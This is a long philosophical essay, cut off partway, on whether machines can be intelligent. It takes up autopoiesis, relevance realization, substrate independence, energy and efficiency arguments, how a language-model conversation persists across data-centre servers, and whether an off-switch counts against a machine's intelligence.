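*Autopoiesis* is the continual production by a system of its own parts and boundary. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, describe it in a living cell as three processes that keep one another going:

- The cell uses food to build its large molecules, including its enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions without being used up.
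- It keeps its interior in a condition in which those molecules can work.
- Its membrane controls what comes in and what goes out.

A cell's enzymes help to build its membrane, the membrane keeps the interior stable, and the enzymes work only in a stable interior. If one of these processes stops, the others stop too. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting the wax it burns, but it doesn't make the wax or the wick, just as a server doesn't make its own chips.

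A cell is also *precarious*, which means that, unlike a stone, it stops existing unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. If a cell lost half of its enzymes every hour and made no new ones, it would have less than 0.1% of them left after ten hours, and long before that it would be unable to rebuild what it had lost.

### Goals of one's own

The philosopher Hans Jonas based an argument about purpose on this condition, and Evan Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo, and Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke have since taken up the argument. Applied to the pump program, it is roughly as follows.

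1. A decision is good or bad only in relation to a goal.
2. For a decision to be good from the point of view of the system that makes it, the goal must be the system's own.
3. A system has goals of its own only if it must act to go on existing.
4. The pump program doesn't have to act to go on existing. A flood is a loss to the station, not to the program.

Therefore nothing counts as a good decision for the program. The people who set its goal are the ones deciding, and the program is their instrument.

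Jaeger and colleagues describe the simplest standard a living thing can have as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison meets this standard without intending anything. Jaeger and colleagues think a system that can't perish, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) make a similar argument about consciousness in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They hold that every conscious subject must be an embodied, autopoietic living thing, so AI is "at best a functional mimic". A reader could accept this and still think that AI decides well.

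As an argument about intelligence, it depends heavily on step 2. The engineer's own survival isn't at stake in the pumping station either. The costs of 10 and 60 are her employer's, and she could still make a good decision about a pump on Thursday if she were leaving the job on Friday and nobody would blame her for a later flood. She has adopted somebody else's goal. A defender can reply that she can do this only because she already has goals of her own, such as earning a living or being proud of her work. This may be how people come to care about pumps, but it doesn't rule out pursuing a goal acquired in another way. Designers can write a goal into a program, and training can give a program a goal that nobody wrote down exactly.

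A bacterium, like a machine, didn't choose its goals. It avoids poison because it descends from bacteria that did, and Jaeger and colleagues attribute this ability to trial and error over countless generations. If selection can give a bacterium a goal, Jaeger and colleagues need to explain why training can't give one to a machine. They answer that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, while a machine's goal comes from outside and serves someone else. That difference is real, but it concerns who benefits from a decision.

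To see whether it also affects skill, suppose engineers wire the pump program so that the first flood destroys it permanently, and no one restarts it from a copy. One pump in 100 is faulty, and no test is available. Leaving a pump in place costs the station 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 on average, and replacing it costs 10.

| Policy for 100 pumps | Expected cost to the station | Program's chance of surviving |
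|---|---|---|
| Leave them all | 60 | 0.99^100 = 0.37 |
| Replace them all | 1,000 | 1 |

The original program's goal is to keep the station's costs down, so it does not replace the pumps. If the rewired program's goal is to survive, it does replace them. It now has something at stake, and the station is much worse off. But each program chooses the best action for its goal, so rewiring changed what counts as success without changing how well the program chooses.

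The rewired program doesn't build or repair itself, so it still isn't precarious in the way a cell is. Anyone who thinks this difference matters to intelligence has to explain what building its own parts would add to the program's choice between leaving a pump and replacing it.

A more promising version of the argument is about forming goals, and it doesn't require life. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticise Legg and Hutter's definition because it starts with an agent that already has a goal. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". A designer couldn't avoid this objection by giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others, since any actions that served one part of it would harm another. Children aren't born with a list of problems to solve, and much of growing up consists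 of finding out what to want. The pump program never does this. But Weinbaum and Veitas intend their account to cover agents and systems in general, so it challenges premise 3, by requiring a further ability, and doesn't affect premise 1.

### Picking out what matters

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that living things have an ability no program can fully have, which they call *relevance realization*. Before a creature can solve a problem, it has to pick out the few features of its surroundings that matter to what it is doing. Which features matter depends on the creature as well as the surroundings. To a paramecium, a single-celled organism, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise barely notices the thickness but has to cope with the way water flows around its large moving body.

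They say that organisms live in a "large world", where problems arrive without clear definitions, while programs work in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the symbols and what counts as a solution. The pump program receives "faulty" or "sound" and returns "leave" or "replace". The engineer had to realise that faults were worth counting and that the colour of the paint and the day of the week were not.

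A larger program could take in more features. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish 2^20 kinds of pump, about a million, and a computer can easily keep a separate count for each. But large numbers are not the main difficulty that Jaeger and colleagues have in mind. Their argument is closer to this:

1. Nobody can list in advance every feature that might turn out to matter, and there may be no end to them.
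2. The features that matter in different situations share no common property by which a rule could recognise them.
3. A program that searches for the relevant features needs a set of candidates to search. Choosing that set is another problem of relevance, which needs its own set of candidates, and so on for ever.
4. Rules of thumb don't help, because the program would first have to recognise which rule suits the situation.
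5. Organisms do pick out what is relevant.

*Therefore* they don't do it just by following an algorithm.

They think organisms do it through continual adjustment between their goals, the actions open to them and the opportunities around them, each of which changes the other two. For example, a bacterium may find sugar and poison in the same place. Whichever way it swims, it meets new opportunities and dangers, which affect what it should do next.

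The regress in step 3 would defeat organisms too if nothing stopped it. For the bacterium, inherited responses stop it, since selection has already favoured bacteria that respond to sugar. But if inheritance can provide a starting point, so can training. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a program's frame always comes from outside, even if only indirectly, as in machine learning without labelled examples. Yet people can fix very little in advance. An alphabet of 26 letters doesn't determine what books people will write. A program given raw sound recordings from the pumps might find that the faulty ones whine at a certain pitch, although nobody had thought of pitch as a feature.

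Their conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because they accept that a program can mimic or approximate relevance realization and deny only that it can capture the whole process. They compare this limit to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of formal mathematics leaves some truths unproved. But no organism notices everything relevant either, as when an engineer overlooks a hot pump. To show that machines must decide worse than organisms, one would have to find tasks where the part a program misses leads it to make bad choices that an organism would avoid, and the comparison with Gödel doesn't identify any.

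Being alive isn't enough for learning from tests. Jaeger and colleagues say that a bacterium can't revise its model of the world from experience and gets new models only through evolution. The pump program isn't alive and understands nothing outside its narrow job, but it changes its policy after three sound pumps.

### Replacing the neurons

The claim that intelligence needs a particular material conflicts with an idea that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made influential in the 1960s. One can describe a computing machine by its states and the steps between them, without mentioning what it is made of. Putnam argued that one could describe a mind in the same way. If he was right, multiple realizability applies to whole minds as well as to small decisions about pumps.

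Octopuses, a common example, perceive things and solve problems with brains organised very differently from human ones. But their brains are still made of neurons, so they show only that the layout can vary. Evidence that the material can vary has to come from machines. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), a preprint about prediction and the compression of information, gives evidence that brains and artificial networks arrive at similar ways of representing the world, in some important cases closely enough to match measured neural responses. This supports multiple realizability for some parts of perception and prediction. It doesn't show that the networks are as intelligent as the brains, and some of the similarity may come from training the networks on pictures and text that people made.

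In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of the engineer's neurons with a tiny electronic device that receives and sends the same signals. The rest of her brain works as before, so she makes the same decisions about pumps. The surgeon then replaces her other neurons one by one, until all of the roughly 86 billion are gone. She still chooses the same pumps to replace, learns from new ones as quickly as she did, and can explain her decisions.

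Anyone who thinks that intelligence requires neurons has to explain what happened to her intelligence. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference. If it faded gradually, none of her decisions got worse, and neither she nor anyone else could notice the change. Neither answer is contradictory, but both separate intelligence from everything people normally use to recognise it.

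The same thought experiment is harder to use for consciousness, because the engineer's consciousness could perhaps fade without affecting what she says or does. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, a Polish article on whether consciousness depends on its substrate, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks it does not. He thinks consciousness depends on the brain's abstract causal organisation, which many materials could have. Someone who disagrees with him can still accept that the engineer with the electronic brain is good at her job.

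### How much of a neuron to copy

The thought experiment assumes that working substitutes for neurons are possible, but whether they are depends largely on what "working" means. The philosopher Rosa Cao has asked how detailed a description of a function must be before we can decide that another material can perform it. The more detailed the description, the fewer materials can perform the function.

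A neuron does more than pass on signals. It releases chemicals that can affect many of its neighbours, strengthens and weakens its connections, takes glucose and oxygen from the blood, and repairs itself. The surgeon could try to copy it at several levels.

| What the substitute has to match | Example | What might do it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Leaving untested pumps after three sound ones | A clerk, a relay machine or a server |
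| The signals between cells | When each neuron fires, and which others it affects | An electronic device with the right connections |
| The cell's chemistry | Taking in glucose, releasing chemicals, repairing damage | Perhaps only something very like a neuron |

Putnam's idea is much weaker at the lowest level. If the engineer's intelligence depends on everything her neurons do, only other neurons may be able to replace them. This is a good objection to the view that someone could copy a particular mind onto a computer by recording only which of its neurons are connected.

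A description that includes every chemical detail of a person's neurons would exclude too much. No two people's neurons match that closely, and even a single neuron's chemistry differs before and after a meal. If having the same ability required such a match, two engineers could never both know how to assess a pump. The description should include only the details that affect the ability in question. Very few affect the pump decision, but nobody knows in advance how much of the chemistry matters for solving many kinds of problems.

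According to *questioning computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the brain to a capitalist economy in which neurons have to work for their food, and thought that this competition for energy may be essential for intelligence. The essay's writer was at first baffled, because software can simulate competition. Genetic algorithms, which keep the more successful of many candidate solutions and vary them, have done so for decades. The writer later came to see some of Dennett's point but was not fully persuaded. The objection still seems strong, because if competition improves the brain's decisions, it does so through a pattern of rewarding some cells and starving others, and a program can copy that pattern without glucose.

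It may be hard to find out which details of the brain matter, because evolution did not keep them separate from the rest. *Is the mind a program?*, another forum essay, explains that a new mechanism in the brain evolves by making use of whatever processes are already there, rather than as a neat module. A chemical that first controlled blood flow might later help to form memories. Someone copying the brain therefore can't assume that the systems controlling blood flow are irrelevant, but someone building a different kind of intelligent machine doesn't need to know which details matter, just as an aircraft designer doesn't need to know which of a bird's muscles also keep it warm.

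### What energy shows

Paul Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, raises a different objection. People who think that the material doesn't matter often have in mind Turing's abstract machine, which has an endless tape and no power supply. Real systems have to get energy from somewhere, and it limits what they can do. His argument is:

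1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that this is not a strict proof, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. The word "depends" raises a further difficulty, since every car journey depends on some fuel, but that doesn't mean they all depend on the same fuel. Likewise, steps 1 and 2 show that every thinking thing needs some material that can supply and use energy. This is compatible with premise 1, which denies only that it needs one particular material.

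Thagard's evidence about brains is more interesting than his argument. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, some 20 watts. Thagard follows researchers who think cooking made the large human brain possible, because cooked food gives more energy for less effort. On this account, a change in the energy supply eventually produced abilities that no other animal has. This shows that the energy supply can determine whether intelligence *evolves*, since each of our ancestors had to find enough food to feed its own brain. A machine that people supply with electricity doesn't have to find its own energy. Thagard also accepts that engineers might achieve full artificial intelligence while ignoring how human minds work.

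Some of his evidence counts against a strong reading of his title. He describes *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate the brain with many small processors that send signals only when needed. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and uses only 70 milliwatts. If arranging silicon differently can save so much energy, much of the extra energy use comes from how engineers have arranged it.

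*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* also attributes some differences in method to energy. Brains have little energy to spare and send signals sparingly, while artificial systems with plenty of computing power can keep far more of their parts active. Similarly, two firms can run equally good delivery services, one with bicycles and the other with lorries, even though their fuel bills and best routes differ.

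### A theory that counts the cost as part of intelligence

Peter David Fagan goes further, because he makes efficiency the definition of intelligence. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines it as

χ = W / I.

W is the useful work that a system brings about in its surroundings, and I is the amount of information it irreversibly destroys in the process. A computer destroys information whenever it clears memory, because the old contents can't be recovered from that memory. By *Landauer's principle*, clearing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules.

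Fagan illustrates the theory with a simulated task in which two systems identify which of several frequencies a signal has. One contains a set of oscillators, each with its own natural rhythm. The oscillator whose rhythm is closest to the signal's synchronises with it, and this identifies the frequency. The other system, which is digital, counts clock ticks between the points where the signal crosses zero, stores the count, clears the counter and starts again.

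Both systems get every answer right, but the digital one destroys far more information because it repeatedly clears its counter. Clearing a 10-bit counter 1,000 times, for example, destroys at least 10,000 bits. The oscillators mostly keep turning and need only a little correction. In Fagan's results, they score about a thousand times higher on χ. He concludes that intelligence is "not strictly substrate-independent".

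That follows from his definition, but a definition that counts the information destroyed in reaching an answer was bound to give different scores to materials that destroy different amounts. Suppose two clerks always make the right decision about a pump, but one keeps all her working and the other rubs out each line to reuse the paper. If the second destroys a thousand times as much information, Fagan's measure makes him a thousandth as intelligent, though nobody who relied on their decisions could tell them apart. Most people would call him less efficient, not less intelligent, just as Legg and Hutter wouldn't rank their clever rat higher for its small brain.

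The energy needed in the example is also tiny. Clearing 10,000 bits requires at least 2.9 × 10^(−17) joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in little more than 10^(−18) seconds. Real circuits use far more than this minimum because of how people build them. Fagan's theory also doesn't favour living tissue as such, since an oscillator can be a simple electrical circuit. He adds that at extreme precision, the energy needed to keep an oscillator's rhythm steady would limit its advantage. The best material therefore depends on the task.

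### When a cost becomes an impossibility

Thagard and Fagan show that some materials need more resources than others to produce the same result. For this to show that a material can't support intelligence, the resources it needs would have to exceed a limit that nobody could raise.

A fixed multiple rarely does this by itself. Suppose a machine needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain to make equally good decisions. It would draw 200 kilowatts, which is far too much for a skull but well within what the mains can supply to a building. If it were 10,000 times slower instead, it would take nearly three hours over a decision that takes a person one second. It would be too slow to steer a car, but it could still do many other tasks, such as choosing which pumps to replace next week.

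However, a method can be unusable if the energy it needs grows exponentially. Suppose a method has to clear one bit for every possible combination of 250 yes-or-no features. It would have to clear 2^250, or about 1.8 × 10^75, bits, which by Landauer's principle would require at least 5 × 10^54 joules. The Sun will give off only about 10^44 joules in ten billion years, so no improvement in engineering would make this method usable.

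But Landauer's principle applies to neurons as well as to silicon, so a brain couldn't use the method either. To exclude silicon and not brains, the energy needed would have to grow exponentially in one material and stay manageable in the other, and this would have to hold for every possible method, not just the one engineers have tried. In Fagan's example, the number of steps the digital system needs grows only in proportion to the precision required, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many steps. That is a large increase, but it is much slower than exponential growth.

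A possible argument for this view comes from physics. As far as anyone knows, the resources an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system in full can grow exponentially with the system's size. If human decisions depended on large-scale quantum processes that nothing less demanding could replace, ordinary digital chips might never match them in practice. A quantum computer might, though, without containing any living tissue. A process that no computer could carry out, which Seth mentions as a possibility, would be a stronger barrier. Discovering that human decisions depend on either kind of process would support the claim that some kinds of machine can't be intelligent in the way people are, but the amount of energy brains use isn't evidence for either.

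### Who objects to silicon

Few of these critics object to silicon itself. Jaeger and colleagues say that the organisation of a living thing is not the same as its physical structure. A cell keeps replacing its molecules and changing the connections between them, and no specific arrangement of parts makes it alive. By their standard, a creature with a different chemistry would qualify if it produced and maintained itself. The argument from precariousness likewise requires a being that must act to go on existing, but doesn't require it to be made of carbon. Froese and Ziemke have asked what an artificial system would need to meet this requirement.

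Searle said that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, but he allowed that Martians made of something else might have them. Cao's question about detail allows for any material that does whatever turns out to matter. Fagan would score a non-carbon organism like anything else, and would also score an ordinary server, though perhaps low. Thagard rejects the general claim that material makes no difference, but he doesn't argue that only carbon would work.

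People who think intelligence requires life would rule out today's servers because of how they are organised. Engineers have made transistors out of carbon nanotubes, and a server built from those would fail the same requirement.

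## Whether it matters that the machine is in a data centre

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and network connections they need. Engineers could build the servers from any suitable material, so someone who objects to the building must be objecting to something other than what the machine is made of. They may think that a machine inside a data centre has no contact with the world. They may doubt that the building contains a single entity, as a person is. Or they may be struck by how much the machine needs from outside.

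### Contact with the world

A person who never left a windowless building would be badly cut off. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, gives a reason to think that computers are much less cut off from each other than people are. He compares how fast an intelligence can compute with how fast it can communicate, and calls the ratio its *embodiment factor*:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate.

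An intelligence with a high embodiment factor is "locked-in", because it works out a great deal but can share hardly any of it. "Embodiment" here has little to do with having arms and legs.

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (operations per second) | 10^10 | 10^18, very uncertain |
| Communication rate (bits per second) | 10^9 | 10^2 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10^16 |

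The human communication rate is rounded up from an estimate of 60 bits per second for talking or reading. The human computing figure is an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain, which may be very different from what a brain does. If each operation produces one bit, the computer can transmit the results of one second of computing in ten seconds, while a person would need 10^16 seconds, or more than 300 million years.

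Lawrence infers that people have had to become clever about communicating. They can't copy each other's model of the world, so each person builds one that includes other people and uses it to guess what they know and want. He describes a woman who has lost her mother. Her partner comes home and, without a word, starts making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that her partner knows. One small signal is enough because each has a detailed model of the other. Lawrence suggests that people also need a model of themselves, and that their sense of self may come from it.

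Computers have less need for any of this because they can send the data. For example, the two copies of the pump program that ended up with different policies can add their results together. They then have 4 faulty and 16 sound pumps on top of the starting counts of 2 and 8. The estimated fault rate is 6/30, or 0.2, so leaving a pump costs 12 on average and both copies should replace it. Sending the counts takes a few bytes, and the copy that had been leaving untested pumps in place changes its policy at once. Combining the counts makes sense only if both stations buy the same sort of pump. Two engineers could also exchange counts, but they could not exchange the feel for a failing pump that each has acquired over twenty years.

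So if Lawrence is right, isolation is hardly the machine's problem. But his ratio is a poor measure of contact with the world, since his communication rate for people leaves out what they see. The ratio also depends on which channel is measured. Suppose a server performs 10^15 operations a second to write a reply that carries 100 bits a second. Its ratio for that channel is 10^13, much nearer to the human figure than to the desktop's. Lawrence thinks the ratio is the basic difference between two kinds of intelligence, and he doesn't use it to deny that machines are intelligent.

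To decide well about pumps, a program needs readings that depend on the pumps' state and a way to act on the pumps. To learn from its decisions, it also needs data on their results. A cable can carry the readings, instructions and results. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a server 1,000 kilometres away takes about ten milliseconds. A touch on the foot takes longer than that to reach a person's brain. Equipment along the way adds further delay, which could matter for catching a falling cup but not for deciding which pumps to replace next week.

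A laptop in the pumping station with no sensors attached has less contact with the pumps than the distant server does. If nobody told the laptop what happened after its recommendations, it couldn't learn from them, however close it was to the pumps.

The critic can reply that the program gets only what somebody chose to measure, so it would miss a hot pump that an engineer in the station could feel. This is a real disadvantage. A thermometer or a camera that the program could aim would help, but a faster cable that still carried only "faulty" or "sound" would not. The robot reply to Searle raises the question of whether such connections give the program's symbols meaning, and the length of the cable makes no difference to that either.

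### One conversation in three cities

The second worry is clearest with language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Suppose an engineer tells a chatbot that a pump is running hot, and the chatbot suggests a test. She reports that the test gave an alarm, and the chatbot recommends replacing the pump. She then asks about an identical pump beside it, and the chatbot takes the alarm into account.

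A server in Vancouver might process a user's first message, one in Virginia her second and one in Texas her third. These locations come from a passage by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, quoted in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026). Each server may be processing other people's conversations at the same time.

The server in Texas has never dealt with the hot pump before. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain how it can carry on:

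1. The *model* is a fixed design together with a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training has set. Each server has a copy.
2. As a server runs the model over a conversation, it calculates further numbers for each token and keeps them in a temporary store called the KV cache.
3. To choose the next token, the model draws on whatever in the cache bears on it.
4. When the conversation moves, the service usually sends only the text, because moving the cache is expensive. The new server runs the model over the text again and rebuilds the cache almost exactly.

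The cache holds much more than the text does. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions when it chooses the token after the first hundred. Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8 million.

Some of these numbers seem to work like plans. Researchers gave the language model Claude a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. A pattern representing "rabbit" was active before Claude began writing that line, which ended in "rabbit". If the same model moves to another server halfway through the line, rebuilding the cache restores the plan. A different model, given the same half-line, might end it with "habit" instead.

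Birch thinks that the companion people seem to be talking to is an illusion. Every step is a separate event, often on a different machine, and he says that only the written record connects them. He compares this to one doctor taking over from another. Keeling and Street answer that a second doctor with the same memories and dispositions would presumably be continuous with the first, and that two running copies of one model are more like that. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections in the cache are far richer than the record. That is a good answer for steps on one server, but a weaker one for the move to Texas, where only the text is sent. Even then, the text and the weights together are enough to recreate the cache.

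### Which thing is intelligent

Several things in this story could be what the engineer is talking to.

| Candidate | When the conversation moves | Does the alarm change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The stored model | Nothing happens, since each city has a copy | No, the weights stay the same |
| The server | Another takes over | Yes, but it also handles strangers' conversations |
| The model as it runs this one conversation | It carries on, or a near-perfect successor does | Yes |
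| The conversation, even if the service switches models | It carries on | Yes |
| The whole service | Nothing happens | In one small part |

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Each quasi-agent is tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not to a stored model or a piece of hardware. The stored model doesn't change as people talk to it, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world keep track of the cart, but a customer who adds a book and later a lamp still has one cart containing both.

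Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify the mind with the model as it runs one conversation. If the service switches to a different model partway through, the new model replaces the old one's inner states with its own, so they would rather say that a second mind has taken over. They also take seriously the idea that the mind is a character, such as the helpful assistant, that one model can play in many conversations at once.

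Keeling and Street think the character emerges between the user and the machine, so it doesn't have to be inside any server. They argue that it has beliefs and desires if attributing these to it predicts the conversation better than describing the hardware would. They don't claim to have shown that this is the right standard for having a mind.

Sharing hardware also makes it hard to say how many minds there are. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers a cluster that interweaves the work for many replies. The cluster is made of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. If the work for one reply would produce consciousness if run alone, the cluster might contain many minds, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

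Shiller's puzzle is about consciousness, and so is much of Birch's argument. Birch allows that a single step of processing might contain something like a momentary mind, and he asks whether any subject persists from one step to the next. Someone wondering whether a chatbot can suffer, or whether it is wrong to delete a conversation, needs to know how many subjects there are and how long each lasts.

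Much less of this carries over to intelligence. If a hospital patient sees three doctors in a day, no single mind follows her case, but her treatment can still be intelligent if each doctor knows what the others found and uses it. Likewise, the chatbot's advice can be intelligent if the answer from Texas takes proper account of the alarm reported in Virginia. Anyone can check this by changing "alarm" to "no alarm" in the second message and seeing whether the third answer changes as it should. To check whether interweaving makes a difference, someone could run the conversation alone, then alongside a thousand others, and compare the quality of the advice.

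It is still necessary to say what one is testing. Weinbaum and Veitas object that standard definitions of intelligence assume an agent with a clear boundary between itself and its environment. Legg and Hutter's score, for example, can't be calculated without first deciding where the agent ends, because it adds up the agent's rewards. The boundary matters most for learning. The stored model learns nothing from the engineer's test. The model running her conversation does use the result, but what it has learned is lost when the conversation ends, unless the service keeps it. A company that later trained on her conversation could improve the model for everyone. So the service may learn from tests even though the file of weights does not, and anyone who confuses the two can make a machine look better or worse than it is.

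Someone can doubt which of these things is intelligent without doubting that at least one of them is. The reader of a clever anonymous letter knows that somebody clever wrote it, but not who. In the chatbot's case there may not be one right answer, because the intelligence may belong to more than one of these things. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that ordinary users feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour, though most of them couldn't say whether they are talking to a model, a running copy or a thread.

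If every candidate failed, the doubt about which one is intelligent would become a doubt about whether any of them is. Birch argues this way about a lasting companion, rejecting each candidate in turn. To do the same for intelligence, a critic would have to show that none of the candidates decides well or learns. But if the advice about the pumps is good, and changes properly when the test result changes, then the model running that conversation decides well and learns within it, and so does the service that contains the model. The critic can still say that these abilities are too narrow or come about in the wrong way, but those objections would apply just as much if everything ran on one machine on the engineer's desk.

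### Power, cooling and staff

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That would supply 47 million human brains at about 20 watts each. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine is wasteful.

- The 946 megawatts is what the site can draw, while the 20 watts is what a brain actually uses.
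- A brain serves one person. If a site of this size were handling ten million conversations at once, each would take about 95 watts, roughly what a whole human body uses.
- A site may be training new models as well as running old ones. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which this site could use in 13 seconds. But once a model is trained, its owners can copy it as often as they like, and every new person has to start again.
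- A data centre's supply also has to run its cooling. The brain's 20 watts leaves out the heart that pumps blood to cool it, and the farms, lorries and kitchens that feed it.

A fair comparison would take one task, such as choosing an antibiotic, and count everything each side uses to do it equally well. The machine might still use more, which would give a hospital good reason to worry about its electricity bill but little reason to think less of the machine's choice.

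Lawrence might disagree, because he counts an agent as more intelligent if it reaches the same goal with the same information and less energy. His example is fetching a ball from over a fence. The direct route takes the least energy, unless an angry neighbour makes it wiser to go round. But the energy in this example is used to carry out the choice. Any good decision-maker would weigh it, like the 10 for replacing a pump, but the example doesn't show how much energy the thinking should use.

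A machine in a data centre also depends on staff and cooling. If the cooling fails, the servers overheat and have to slow down or stop. If nobody replaces broken parts, the service gradually fails. But people depend on outside support too. A patient on dialysis needs a machine, an electricity supply and trained nurses, and nobody thinks her chess is less intelligent because of it. Most people in cities would soon be in trouble without farmers and waterworks. The patient's body works to keep her alive and a server does no such work, but that difference counts against the server only if an intelligent being must be precarious.

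A program in a large data centre is less dependent on any one machine than a person is on their brain, which can't be replaced. If a server fails, another can take over from the saved records.

### Moving to another building

Moving the pump program to another building would not change its decisions if it kept its counts and sensors. Suppose it has seen two sound pumps, so its counts stand at 2 and 10 and one more sound pump will change its policy. Its owners then copy the program and its counts to a data centre in another country, connect the copy to the same sensors and delete the original. When the third sound pump is recorded, the estimated fault rate falls to 2/13 and the program starts leaving untested pumps in place, as it would have done without the move.

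| Changes with the move | Stays the same |
|---|---|
| The chips and the building | The rule for deciding |
| The delay on the cable | The counts it has built up |
| The electricity supplier and the staff | What it decides for a given set of readings |
| The country's laws, and who can get at the machine | How it revises its decisions after new results |

If the owners forget to copy the counts, the program starts again from 2 and 8. After the next sound pump its estimate is 2/11, and it goes on replacing pumps it should leave. It loses what it had learnt, but the same would happen if someone wiped the counts in the old building.

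A language model passes the same test with small qualifications. Rebuilding its cache on other chips can produce slight numerical differences, which Beckmann and Butlin think are probably too small to change something like the plan to end on "rabbit". They leave open whether the original continues the conversation or a successor that has reconstructed its history does. If the original also keeps running, there are two of them. The advice is as good after the move as before, however these questions of identity and number are answered.

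A thermostat also works the same way in any building, so passing the test doesn't make a program intelligent. The test also doesn't cover a move that changes the program's connections, such as putting it into a robot with hands, which could let it notice hot pumps and learn things it couldn't have learnt before. But if the data centre were across the road from the pumping station, and its address were the only objection to calling the program intelligent, someone could make the program intelligent by carrying the server over the road, even though its answers about the pumps would stay the same.

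## Whether an off-switch counts against intelligence

A machine's owners can turn it off wherever its server is. Turing mentioned a lever and a power supply without treating either as an obstacle to thinking, but he didn't answer every argument that the switch matters. Some people believe that anything others can turn off is only a tool. Others believe that something people can stop has no continuous mind, or that something people can restore unharmed has nothing at stake. A good reply to one of these arguments may not answer the other two.

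### Two machines and one switch

The argument about tools runs as follows.

1. If people can turn a thing off whenever they like, they control it.
2. Whatever people control in this way is their tool.
3. A tool has no intelligence of its own. Any intelligence in its work belongs to the people who use it.

*Therefore* a machine that people can turn off has no intelligence of its own.

Suppose a factory builds two machines to run the pump program. They are identical except that one has an off-switch, which nobody ever presses, and the other has its power supply buried in concrete, where nobody can reach it. Both start with counts of 2 and 8 and receive the same readings. After three sound pumps, both start leaving untested pumps in place, and they follow the same steps to the same answers in every later test.

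According to the argument, only the machine in concrete could be intelligent. Cutting the wire behind the other machine's switch would then make it possible for that machine to be intelligent too, and reconnecting the wire would rule it out again, though none of its decisions would change.

A machine that knew about its off-switch might behave differently, just as an employee may give timid advice if her boss can dismiss her at any moment. But the machines would then differ in what they know and what they are trying to achieve, and a tester could look for the difference in their decisions. The pump program has no information about its switch, so the switch can't affect its advice.

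The third step is the weak one. An anaesthetist can make a chess grandmaster unconscious for an afternoon without acquiring the grandmaster's talent. Roman slaveholders had power of life and death over people who taught their children and treated their illnesses. Regarding these people as property was a terrible wrong, but the learning and skill still belonged to the teachers and doctors. Control over a machine is evidence about its autonomy and perhaps its legal position, but finding out whether it decides well requires looking at its decisions.

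### The sleeping mathematician

People who worry about continuity think of a mind as an ongoing process. On this view, cutting the power ends the process in the machine, and a new one starts later with access to some old records. No mind in the machine would then last long enough to be intelligent.

An off-switch doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence, because being able to do something is different from doing it now. A mathematician who is asleep isn't proving anything, but she can still prove theorems in the sense that matters to a university that wants to hire her. Nobody thinks she stops being intelligent every night.

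A sleeping mathematician still has the capacity to prove theorems, since she only has to wake up to use it. A newborn baby might also prove theorems one day, but would need years of learning first. A switched-off pump program is like the mathematician if its storage keeps its counts, because it can carry on from them when its owners turn it back on. If losing power erased the counts, the program would lose that part of its capacity.

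A good objection to this comparison is that a sleeping brain is busy all night, so the mathematician never really stops. General anaesthesia is closer to being switched off, because the patient doesn't respond to a surgeon's knife and can't work anything out. But anaesthetic drugs usually change the brain's electrical activity without ending it. Anyone who thinks a mind needs unbroken activity can therefore count the sleeper and the patient as intelligent and still deny that the machine is. A fairer comparison would be with a brain that falls electrically silent and then recovers.

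### A silent brain that recovers

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation completely. At normal body temperature, this would damage the brain within minutes, so they cool the patient first, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. The technique is called *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*.

*Intraoperative electroencephalogram guided deep hypothermia*, by Murashita and Pochettino, describes operations on 157 patients, 141 of whom had an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The surgeon cooled the patient until the EEG showed no waves, and only then stopped the circulation.

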